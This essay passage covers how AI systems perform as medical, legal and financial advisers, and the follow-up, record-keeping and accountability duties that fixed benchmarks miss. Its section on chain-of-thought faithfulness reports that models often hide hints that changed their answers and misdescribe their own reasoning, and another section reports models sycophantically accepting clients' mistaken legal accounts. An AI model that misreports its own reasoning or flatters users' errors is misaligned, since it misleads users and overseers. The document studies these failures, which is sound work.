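Raman and colleagues tried to work out how much each cause contributed to the fall from 95% to 34%. They argue that every benchmark rests on two kinds of assumptions about how people will use the system. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as who writes the question and whether the system gets one message or several. Researchers can check these by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether the patient acts on the advice. Checking these requires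 data on what people do, which question-and-answer benchmarks don't contain.

They treat the gap as a sum of terms, one for each assumption, and estimate the terms by dropping the assumptions one at a time.

| Who supplies the facts and who decides | Condition identified | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written case in a single message; the model decides | 95% | |
| Patient-written question in a single message; the model decides | 83% | −12 points |
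| Patient and model exchange several messages; the model decides | 64% | −19 points |
| Patient and model exchange several messages; the patient decides | 34% | −30 points |

By this calculation, task assumptions account for 31 points and outcome assumptions for 30. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close about half of the gap, but that addressing the other half would require experiments with real users.

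Raman and colleagues warn that the division depends on the order of the steps. If they had introduced conversation before patients' own wording, the 12 and the 19 might have been different, although they would still have added up to 31. The 31 and the 30 might also have been different if the patient's decision had come earlier. The final 30 points are whatever remained after the other steps, so they include any cause that nobody thought to separate. Raman and colleagues offer the figures as an illustration from one trial and say that they may not generalise.

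Even a rough division of the fall helps show how the law would treat it. The 31 points concern things a competent adviser is expected to handle, namely understanding a badly worded question and keeping track of a conversation. Oddly, conversation made the models worse, whereas a doctor can use it to find out what the patient left out.

The last 30 points are harder to assign. Suppose the model named the right condition among four possibilities and the participant picked another. An adviser has to make herself understood, so a reply is poor advice if an ordinary reader cannot pick out the important part, even if the right answer is in it. But a doctor is not negligent if a patient understands her advice and ignores it. The percentages do not show how many participants were confused and how many disagreed.

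### Health workers who liked the advice

Trained staff might make better use of a model than the public does. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The 21 participating health workers came from a profession whose members train for a three-year diploma and often stand in for doctors in understaffed public clinics. After seeing a patient, the worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments on it, and could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient afresh and provided the actual treatment. The doctor later rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which was which.

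The workers reported that the tool helped them give better care in 95% of encounters, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the doctors saw little improvement. They judged that 43% of plans missed a diagnosis both before and after revision, while the share that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to about 36%.

The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whether or not the worker had ordered any, which let them check whether the model had directed tests to the patients who needed them. On balance, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive, which was sensible in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. But they added 27 anaemia tests to find one case, and 15 urine tests to find one infection. Most of the patients who had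 anaemia or a urinary tract infection still had no test for it in their plan.

Academic doctors who read only the written notes rated the model's comments more favourably than the doctors who had examined the patients. They reviewed notes for 59 patients, whom the researchers had picked mostly because the first doctor's ratings were extreme. In the academics' ratings, the model's comments cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. In the examining doctors' ratings of the same patients, the drop was about 4 points, which could easily be chance. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and much of the difference seems to come from patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended extra care. But they could not see anything the worker had left out of the notes.

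The model worked from the worker's note, which left out any symptom the worker had not asked about. To find out how much this mattered, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the worker's record of the patient's symptoms and signs with the doctor's and ran the model again. Its suggestions about tests moved closer to the doctor's choices, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the doctor's. Missing facts therefore explain some of the disappointing result, but probably not most of it.

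Raman and colleagues count this study as an example of a failed outcome assumption, because the workers' good opinion of the tool had been used as a proxy for better decisions. The workers were also not very good at picking out the model's better suggestions. They followed about a third of its suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 53% of all its suggestions.

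### Are the models simply out of date?

All of these experiments used old models. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ came out in 2024, and the Kano study ended before OpenAI released GPT-5. Models have improved so much since then that a supporter can reasonably say the results describe a past generation. Repeating Bean and colleagues' trial with current models and real users would best answer this objection, but no such repeat seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Several newer studies do test models with simulated clients. *MedPI* (2026), for example, found that GPT-5 scored comparatively well on core medical competence, but still well below what the researchers thought safe deployment would require.

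In July 2026, Hua and colleagues studied the first few messages of conversations between four invented patients and OpenAI's chat-latest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models told the vomiting patient how to look after himself, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that early advice is not always wrong. Eight of the 12 first replies also asked at least three useful questions, though a sick person may stop reading before reaching them.

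Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three models recognised possible ketoacidosis and told him to get urgent care. They had the medical knowledge and lacked only that fact, so they would very likely have passed the written version of his case.

The researchers then told the models to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice, and premature home-care advice disappeared from the first replies. In a further experiment, a simulated patient disclosed only what the model asked about, until a scripted message revealed the skipped insulin. One of the three runs without the new instruction uncovered the diabetes before that message, compared with none of the three with it. The instruction made the models ask questions earlier, but not reliably the right ones. With four patients, one run per condition and no doctors for comparison, the study cannot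 establish how common the problem is, but it does show that models from 2026 still had it.

The evidence on escalation is mixed. In Hua and colleagues' tests, the models usually ended up recommending suitably cautious care. Hua and colleagues also describe an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in which the system directed more than half of the true emergencies to an assessment within one or two days instead of an emergency department. Good triage nurses hear relatives play down symptoms every day and learn to discount it. When the case description included friends or relatives doing this, the system's advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6).

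### Legal questions with a fact missing

The best recent evidence on law comes from the main part of Zhang and colleagues' work. For each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, they prepared two versions of a client's consultation. One contained all the important facts, and the other left out details that the court's decision had depended on. The researchers could then compare a model's prediction for each of the client's claims with the court's ruling.

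In a pilot study, three advanced models received incomplete consultations with no special instruction to ask questions. They explicitly told the client in only 4 to 7% of cases that essential facts were missing. In 34 to 41%, they predicted the verdict anyway, which from a solicitor would be a guess that could harm the client.

Zhang and colleagues then instructed ten models to ask questions when they needed to, one at a time. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones, on a scale where guessing would give about 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The researchers also tested whether models could write a useful question when required to ask one. Given two attempts, Claude Opus 5 produced no useful question in 26% of consultations, and the other models did worse. The models had the most trouble with disputes about an amount of money, perhaps because the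 relevant facts were scattered across many small figures.

Asking questions improved the predictions. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with the courts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on the incomplete consultations, 0.52 after asking its own questions and 0.65 when it received all the facts. Its questions closed about 40% of the gap between its scores with incomplete and complete facts. GPT-5.6 Sol's questions closed about a quarter of its gap. Across all ten models, scores after questioning were on average 24% lower than scores with complete facts.

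In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5 scored lower after exchanges that failed to bring out the missing facts than it did without asking anything. It scored 0.39 after those exchanges and 0.56 after exchanges that did bring out the facts. Counting a system's questions would therefore be a poor way to measure its judgment. *PLawBench* (2026), another test of legal consultation, scores what a model asks about, deducting points if it dwells on the client's feelings or fear of retaliation and neglects to ask about the contract or the payment.

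A client's story can be wrong as well as incomplete. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models on consultations with confused or misinformed clients, describes a tendency it calls legal sycophancy, in which a model accepts the client's account, including her mistakes about the law, and bases a professional-sounding opinion on it. The models performed worst when clients most needed guidance. A tenant who says that her landlord "broke the contract" may be describing something the contract allows, so her lawyer needs to read the contract first.

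Zhang and colleagues' experiments used language models as clients, and these were more cooperative than many real clients. The cases all came from Chinese civil law, and no human lawyers took the test. Predicting a verdict is also only part of legal advice. Still, the models tested were current and had explicit instructions to ask questions when they needed to, so their age is not a plausible explanation for the result.

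### One answer about risk

In financial advice, a fact can be present but unclear. Advisers usually ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, and people's answers are unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an American survey in which the same households answered this question in 2007 and 2009. In 41% of the households, the person chose a different answer the second time. The financial crisis explains some of the changes, but many people's answers also changed in a smaller study over six uneventful months.

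Bakshi and colleagues gave seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the profiles of 800 of these households and asked what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. Each household appeared twice, with every fact the same except the answer about risk. Where that answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical question moved it by at most 4 points. For Anna's client, who inherited £20,000, a 30-point change would move £6,000 into or out of stocks because she answered the risk question differently.

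*One Size Fits None* (2026) found that a client's stated tolerance for risk largely decided the models' recommendations, while age, income, time horizon and need for ready cash counted for little. Suitability also depends on those facts, because they show what a client can afford to lose. When Bakshi and colleagues set stated risk tolerance to zero on a ten-point scale for 100 households, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age or wealth. The models seem to rely unusually heavily on this one answer. A human adviser who relied on it as heavily would have the same problem, and Bakshi and colleagues do not claim that models advise worse than people.

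Warning the models that the answer might be unreliable had the side effect of raising the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any risk. The models gave the answer less weight and defaulted to a standard middling portfolio. An adviser who doubted the answer would check with the client, who might well have meant it.

Going back to the client worked very well in the one experiment that tried it, in which Bakshi and colleagues added a scripted clarifying question. When the client's reply corrected an earlier answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded when the client confirmed that her attitude had really changed. One question was enough because the researchers already knew which fact was doubtful. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), models asked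 human participants their own questions, but they too began with a list of the preferences they had to collect. Neither experiment tests whether a model would notice, without prompting, that a client's answer about risk needs checking.

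## What does a duty to follow up require that a single test case cannot show?

Some facts reach an adviser only after she has given her advice. A blood result comes back, a court deadline gets closer, or a client retires. Whether she must then act depends on what she agreed to do for the client. If she must, she often has to act without anyone asking her a question, whereas a fixed test case always includes one.

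### Duties that continue after the advice

A doctor who orders a test must make sure someone reads the result and acts on it. She should also tell the patient which symptoms to come back for and how soon, which British doctors call safety-netting. The General Medical Council expects a doctor who prescribes a drug to make sure suitable arrangements exist for monitoring and review.

Lawyers work to deadlines that a client may not know about. If the woman who slipped on a wet floor had hired a solicitor in 2025, he might have told her the correct deadline for her claim and then forgotten to start it. His answer would pass the test case, but she would probably lose her right to sue. An English court can let a late injury claim go ahead, but no competent solicitor relies on that. Under the official comment on the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer should keep the client informed,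 see the matter through unless the relationship ends first, and clear up any doubt about whether he still acts for the client.

How much follow-up a client can expect depends on the engagement. In its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires an investment adviser to provide advice and monitoring as often as the client's best interest demands, within the scope of the agreed relationship. An adviser in an ongoing relationship who charges a regular fee based on the client's assets has a relatively extensive duty to monitor. One who draws up a single plan for a single fee probably has no such duty. Adviser and client can also agree on a schedule, such as quarterly reviews, if the adviser explains it fully and the client gives informed consent.

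An ongoing adviser will generally also have to keep the client's profile up to date. The SEC says the adviser may have to ask new questions after a change in tax law, or after learning that the client has retired or that her marital status has changed. Some products need much closer attention. An adviser who puts an ordinary investor into a complex fund designed for short-term trading has to monitor it daily.

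A broker's duty is much narrower because the rule for brokers applies at the time of the recommendation, as the SEC's staff confirm in *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020). In its interpretation for advisers, the SEC quotes the legal scholar Arthur Laby, who wrote that a broker has no duty to monitor an account in which the customer makes the trading decisions. But if a broker agrees to monitor the account, the rule also covers the implied recommendation to hold that he makes when he reviews it and suggests no change, according to an SEC press release.

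Suppose Anna, who recommended a share fund to a client with a steady job, worked in the United States. If she were a broker who had agreed only to recommend an investment, she would have no duty to check a year later whether the client still had the job. If she were an adviser with an ongoing engagement and heard that the client had lost the job, she would probably have to ask whether the client could still bear the risk. A test case that describes the client and asks for a suitable fund usually leaves out what Anna agreed to do, so its author cannot say whether she has to follow up.

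The SEC holds automated advisers to the same duties. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Staff Issues Risk Alert for Advisers*, a law firm's summary of a 2021 alert, reports that SEC staff sent deficiency letters to nearly all of the "robo-advisers" they examined. The examinations also covered marketing and data protection, so the letters are only weak evidence of poor monitoring.

### Six weeks on a blood-pressure drug

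David is 52 and has high blood pressure but no other illness. On day one his doctor prescribes ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, which is a common type of drug that widens the blood vessels. ACE inhibitors can impair the kidneys and raise potassium in the blood, which can disturb the heartbeat. The doctor therefore has to check David's kidney function and potassium before David starts the drug, ask what else he takes, and explain the material risks.

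She also has to arrange follow-up. The Specialist Pharmacy Service, an NHS body that advises on medicines, lists a blood test within one to two weeks for a patient like David, a blood-pressure check within a month, and yearly blood tests once he is stable. A patient whose kidneys were already getting worse would need the first test within seven days.

David's result arrives in week two and shows that his creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter less well, has risen 40%, from 80 to 112 micromoles per litre. Doctors expect some rise after a patient starts an ACE inhibitor, but British guidance recommends further action when it exceeds 30%.

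Guidance varies on what to do about the ramipril. The UK Kidney Association advises doctors to repeat the test, stop the drug and consider other causes. The Specialist Pharmacy Service advises looking first for causes such as dehydration or anti-inflammatory painkillers, and stopping the drug or reducing the dose only if the rise persists. West Hampshire CCG's *Changes in kidney function and serum potassium during ACEI/ARB/diuretic treatment* (2023), a local NHS guideline, recommends a clinical review and a repeat test within five to seven days. A court applying *Bolam* could well accept any of these approaches. It would be very unlikely to accept a doctor leaving the result unread, because all three approaches require somebody to contact David.

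His doctor phones him, learns that he has been taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, and tells him to stop. She repeats the test a week later, and his creatinine has fallen to 88.

In week six David messages the surgery to ask for more ramipril and mentions that his lip swelled up on Sunday and was back to normal the next day. ACE inhibitors such as ramipril occasionally cause this kind of swelling, sometimes weeks or months after a patient starts them, and another episode could affect his tongue or throat and block his breathing. A competent doctor would tell him to stop taking ramipril at once, arrange a different kind of drug, and explain when to call an ambulance. A doctor who simply renewed the prescription would probably be in breach.

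Suppose a test author writes up David's first appointment. The case gives his age, blood pressure and blood results, and the answer key requires ramipril, a blood test within two weeks and a warning about side effects. A doctor who later ignores the message about the lip would pass, as would one who acts on it, because both gave the same answer on day one. Adding more day-one cases would not help, because nothing distinguishes the two doctors until week six.

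Separate cases for week two and week six would be worth writing, but a case about a man on ramipril with a swollen lip presents the two facts together. David's doctor reads about the swelling in a message about something else and has to connect it with a drug she prescribed six weeks earlier. Separate cases also always give the system the new information. If David had skipped his blood test, no result would have arrived in week two, and the surgery would have had to notice that it was missing.

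### How models handle long conversations

A system looking after David would at least have to handle facts that arrive one at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, simple arithmetic and summarising documents. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asked only how long a boy would need to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages added how fast he made snowballs, how many he wanted and how quickly they melted.

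The models averaged 90% when they received all the information at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces over several messages. Rewording explains little of the drop, because scores stayed at about 95% of their original level when the researchers put the same pieces into a single message.

Splitting the instructions mainly made the models less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. They defined a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score, roughly its best run in ten, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. The best and worst runs on the same instruction then differed by about 50 points, and a client could not tell which kind of run she had got. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early, and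 rely too heavily on it when more information arrived.

None of these tasks involved professional advice, and the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. But the simulated users always supplied every necessary fact in the end, which real clients often don't. Laban and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated the problem.

Newer medical studies also report declines, though the causes are less clear. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used 238 conversations from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer patients' questions. The study gave five models each patient's messages in order, and a model judge compared every reply with the doctor's. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. After a wrong reply, GPT-5 got the next one wrong 38.6% of the time,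 compared with 6.3% after a correct reply.

Munnangi and Savage conclude that the main cause of these figures is that follow-up questions are harder in themselves, not that early mistakes misled the models later. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with the doctors' own, GPT-5 did even worse, scoring 50.0 on the third question. The scoring may also contribute. When a patient writes mainly to say thanks, many replies are sensible, but the judge marked down any that omitted a warning the doctor had given. Some patients' problems are also harder than others from start to finish, which would make wrong answers cluster even if none of them caused the next.

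*MedRoundsQA* (September 2026) gave models up to 20 turns to reach a diagnosis. They were right 13 to 39 percentage points less often than when they received a standardised record. The 19 points that Raman and colleagues attributed to conversation in the trial with the public fall within that range. Asking about more items did not reliably improve accuracy. Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate model in conversation, was right in 42% of cases but covered only 14% of the items on the researchers' list, while HuatuoGPT, a medical model, covered 37% and was right in 36% of cases.

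*MedKGEval* (2025) found that diagnosis and history-taking tended to get worse as consultations got longer, though less so for large general-purpose models. Difficult cases probably take longer, so length may not be the cause.

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites evidence that models may also abandon a correct early assessment in favour of a later suggestion. David's doctor should change her mind about ramipril when she hears about his lip, but not just because a friend told him another drug is better.

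Even the longest of these conversations is a poor substitute for six weeks of care. Munnangi and Savage acknowledge that their test does not cover a patient who returns days later with a new symptom, as David did.

### Putting time into a test

A developer could come closer to testing follow-up by adding dates to Laban and colleagues' method. David would first consult the system on day one. The system would receive his blood result in week two, among other patients' results, and his message in week six. The developer would start a new conversation on each date, so the system would have to find the ramipril in its own records. In another version, David would miss his blood test, and the developer would check whether the system sent him a reminder.

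Some of this would be easy to mark, since a program can check whether the system contacted David within two days of an abnormal result. Deadlines work like rules, so fixed test cases suit them well. But judging what the system told him would be as hard as before.

A model that stores earlier facts will not necessarily use them. In a further experiment on four of the tasks, Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat everything revealed so far in each new message. GPT-4o's average rose only from 59% to 65%, compared with 93% when it received the complete instruction at the start. A current model may do better, but a developer would need to test both whether it keeps its records and whether it uses them.

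The simulation gives the system an inbox, a calendar and a way to contact David. A chatbot that only replies to messages has none of these, so it cannot follow up with David if he does not come back, however well it interprets kidney results. If David uses such a chatbot, a pass in the simulation is evidence about a different product.

The developer could reply that such a chatbot resembles the American adviser who sells a single plan and has no duty to monitor it. This is reasonable for some questions, because someone who only wants to know what ramipril does needs no reminder in week two. The chatbot can also tell users that it will not follow up, list the symptoms that need a doctor and explain when to have a blood test, and a test can check its replies for all of this.

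The comparison no longer holds once a system starts or continues treatment. David needs the blood test regardless of the terms of service, and Utah's medical board considers a fresh assessment necessary even for a refill. The company running the system would have to arrange for someone to receive his result and call him. A simulation leaves out problems such as a wrong phone number or a result left unread while the doctor is on holiday. To find out whether the arrangement works, the company would have to follow real patients and count how many with abnormal results heard from someone in time.

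## Why are records part of the standard, and can a test check them?

A company can count the patients it called back only if it recorded every result and every call. Professionals keep such records for this and several other reasons, and their regulators treat a missing or careless record as a fault in itself.

### What records are for

In week six, David's usual doctor may be on holiday. The doctor covering for her has never met him, and his message mentions only the ramipril and the swollen lip. She can learn from the notes when he started the drug, how his kidneys reacted and what her colleague did about it. *Medical records* (2019), from Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, recommends recording enough detail for a colleague to take over a patient's care without relying on anyone's memory.

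Records matter again if the client complains. If Anna's unlucky client sued her three years later, neither of them would clearly remember what Anna had asked about the job or said about the risk. A court would probably trust a note Anna wrote on the day more than either woman's memory.

*Good Medical Practice* (2024), the General Medical Council's core guidance, requires records to be clear, accurate, legible and contemporaneous, meaning made at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. They should usually include the clinical findings, the drugs and tests proposed or provided, what the doctor told the patient, and any concerns or preferences of the patient's that might affect later care. They should also include the doctor's decisions, including decisions to do nothing, and whether and when to review them. Mrs Montgomery's repeated worry about her baby's size is the sort of concern to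 record.

Under the rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm that advises a retail client must normally give her a written suitability report before she buys. In the report, the firm explains how its recommendation fits her objectives and circumstances, including how long she can invest, what she knows about investing, her attitude to risk and how much she can afford to lose. It must also tell her whether she is likely to need a periodic review. The firm keeps a copy and records the product it recommended and the date and time of the advice. A firm that automates its advice is still responsible for assessing suitability.

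In the United States, the SEC requires brokers to record the information they collect from and give to each retail customer under Regulation Best Interest, and generally to keep those records for at least six years. The SEC decided not to require brokers to document the basis of every recommendation, although it encourages them to do so for complex products. A broker's file can therefore be complete without explaining why he recommended a particular fund.

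The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokers under the SEC. Its guidance for 2026, *GenAI*, says that FINRA's record-keeping rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, warns that brokers may have to review and retain a chatbot's replies as communications.

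### When the record is missing

English courts have long been willing to hold missing evidence against the person who should have kept it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

Berz traces the same principle through two modern cases. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required, so the Court of Appeal judged the worker's evidence more generously and treated the employer's with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a judge refused to draw an inference from a missing call log. The defendant had no duty to preserve it, and a court must also consider how closely the missing material relates to the alleged breach.

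Berz argues that courts could extend this approach to AI. If a hospital deletes a system's outputs, or never records how its doctors weighed them, the patient may be unable to prove what went wrong. A court could then interpret the remaining evidence in the patient's favour. None of Berz's leading cases involved AI, and the patient would still have to prove the claim.

Suppose David had sent his message about the swollen lip to a company's chatbot, which told him to keep taking ramipril, and the company deleted the conversation a month later. If the company had a duty to keep the conversation, a court could more easily believe David's account of the reply; otherwise, he might need a screenshot. So a regulator that waives a record-keeping duty, as Utah did with a patient-record duty for its prescribing pilot, may make a later claim harder to prove.

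Another doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), lets a court infer carelessness from the accident alone. Berz doubts the doctrine will help many patients, because even a well-tested system makes some mistakes and several organisations may share control of the system.

### What someone would need to reconstruct AI advice

An investigator can often reconstruct a consultation from a doctor's note and testimony, but nobody can cross-examine a language model about a conversation it had three years ago, and the company may have replaced the model since. An investigator would need at least the following.

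| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, with dates | To see what the client disclosed, what the system asked and what it advised |
| The model version and its settings | To know which system gave the advice, since a company can change the model without renaming the product |
| The system instructions, which the company adds to every conversation and users usually cannot see | To learn whether the company told the system to ask fewer questions or avoid a subject |
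| Retrieved documents and stored facts about the client | To find out whether the system used outdated guidance or had David's prescription in front of it |
| Any human review | To establish who checked the advice, what they saw and what they changed |

FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review the outputs. It says firms "may want to consider" these steps, so a broker would not break a rule just by ignoring them. FINRA also warns that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, can be difficult to audit.

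Running the same model again is a poor substitute for a log. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same conversation can go well once and badly the next time, as Laban and colleagues found. A good reply in the rerun would not show that David had received a good reply.

### The European logging duty

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement. Systems it classes as high-risk must log events automatically, and an organisation that uses one must monitor it and keep the logs for at least six months, as Berz explains.

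These duties have not started yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Under the original Act, those products include many medical devices.

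Many advisory systems will fall outside the duty even then. The Act's list includes triaging emergency patients and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary investment advice or legal advice to private clients. A chatbot that tells someone where to invest £20,000 may have to keep records under financial rules, but probably not under the AI Act.

Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. German law, for example, generally gives a claimant three years. Unless another law required longer storage, a hospital could delete its logs after seven months, still comply with the Act, and have no logs to show a court two years later.

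### A log of what was said and a record of why

A complete log might show that a system told David to keep taking ramipril, but not whether it overlooked his swollen lip or wrongly attributed the swelling to an insect bite. A doctor can record that reasoning in one line of a note. Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply. A company can store this text or ask the model for an explanation afterwards. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

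A model's account of how it reached an answer often doesn't match what it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

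A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the model then switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and an honest explanation should mention it. In one such test that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the hinted answer 74 to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did about half the time. Patients give hints like this without meaning to, as when the man who had skipped his insulin suggested food poisoning.

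In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to support its reasoning with quotations from the question, then deleted the quoted passages one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. The researchers see this as likely evidence, though not proof, that the models had not relied on their stated reasons. It is weaker evidence than the hints, because a doctor with five good reasons for a diagnosis would usually keep the diagnosis after losing one. The same objection may apply to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than wrong ones.

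Faithfulness varies widely between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave hints to 12 open-weight models and found that they acknowledged the hints' influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count showed mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. This measure is crude, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it, but a company that stores only the final answers may be discarding the more informative part of the record.

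These experiments are limited evidence about professional advice. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that hint tests can overstate the problem, and nearly all the questions were multiple-choice. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in assessing clinical reasoning and identifies only one direct clinical test, the deletion experiment by Afolabi and colleagues.

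An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Suppose a system writes in a suitability report that the client can afford a loss because she has six months' wages in the bank. The client can correct that reason if it is wrong, and a regulator can check it against the conversation and ask whether it justifies the advice. Neither needs to know how the model arrived at its recommendation. The explanation is much less reliable for finding the cause of a mistake. If the company wants to know why its system ignored David's lip, engineers who rely on the model's explanation may investigate the wrong fault.

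Many researchers use explanations in this second way. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked. They recommend keeping chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but testing their faithfulness before relying on them as explanations.

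### Errors in notes that AI systems write

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to the consultation and draft a note for the doctor to check. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. They found an invention rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

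Those rates are higher than they look, because a note contains many sentences. If a note has twenty, and errors occur independently, about one note in eight would contain a serious invention. (Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would make the true share of affected notes lower.)

Studies comparing AI notes with human notes disagree. A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* gave five standardised primary care cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers. Raters scored the AI notes lower, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). At a South African hospital, however, AI notes were better than the doctors' handwritten ones in 48 of 49 real consultations and equal in the other. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, a preprint about that trial, reports that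 the handwritten notes had at least five times the rate of clinically significant errors. Much of the difference between the studies may come from the human notes, since people taking notes for a study probably write fuller ones than doctors in a busy hospital.

Omissions are harder to catch than inventions because the remaining text still reads well, an expert told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. He added that an AI scribe can record only what someone says aloud, so it misses physical findings that the doctor notices but does not mention. Adding a camera reduces some omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found that a scribe with video got only 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories, but in one of those errors it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

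Invented details can be just as dangerous. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic reports finding "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about his cancer treatment. The cardiologist caught it before signing. If a chatbot advises David at home and writes its own summary, no doctor reads the summary before it becomes the record. The company can reduce this risk by also keeping the full conversation, which is easy when the client types. But a doctor who takes over David's care will want half a page, and *For the record*, a review of AI documentation, points out that deciding what to leave out takes clinical judgment.

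### What a test can check

Developers can test much of this with fixed test cases. In a simulated consultation, the test author knows every fact that David disclosed and everything the system told him. A program can check whether the note includes the drug, the dose, the blood test and its date. A person or a model judge can compare each sentence with the conversation and count the invented details. Omissions are harder to score, because someone has to decide which facts mattered. A more practical check is to give the note, without the conversation, to a doctor who doesn't know David and ask her what she would do about his swollen lip.

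A developer can also test retrieval by having someone request the full record of a conversation from six weeks earlier, then checking whether the system can produce every item in the table, unaltered and matched to the right client. Hint tests can show how far to trust the stored reasoning, at least for the kinds of influence the developer thinks to try.

A test before launch cannot show whether the company will still have the records years later. The company might change suppliers, shorten its storage period to save money or protect privacy, or go out of business. NHS guidance sets a 25-year retention period for maternity records, and Mrs Montgomery's case ended more than fifteen years after the birth. To check record-keeping over such periods, an auditor would have to pick real clients at random from several years ago and ask for their files. A service that launched this year has no old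 files, so the auditor could examine only its storage policy, contracts and backups.

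## Who answers for advice given by a machine?

A client who obtains the file still needs someone to answer for what is in it. If her adviser was a doctor, a solicitor or an authorised financial firm, the law had already established who is responsible before she sought advice. If it was an AI system, responsibility depends on who offered it to her and what they said it was for, and several lawsuits over this question are still ongoing.

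### The parts of accountability

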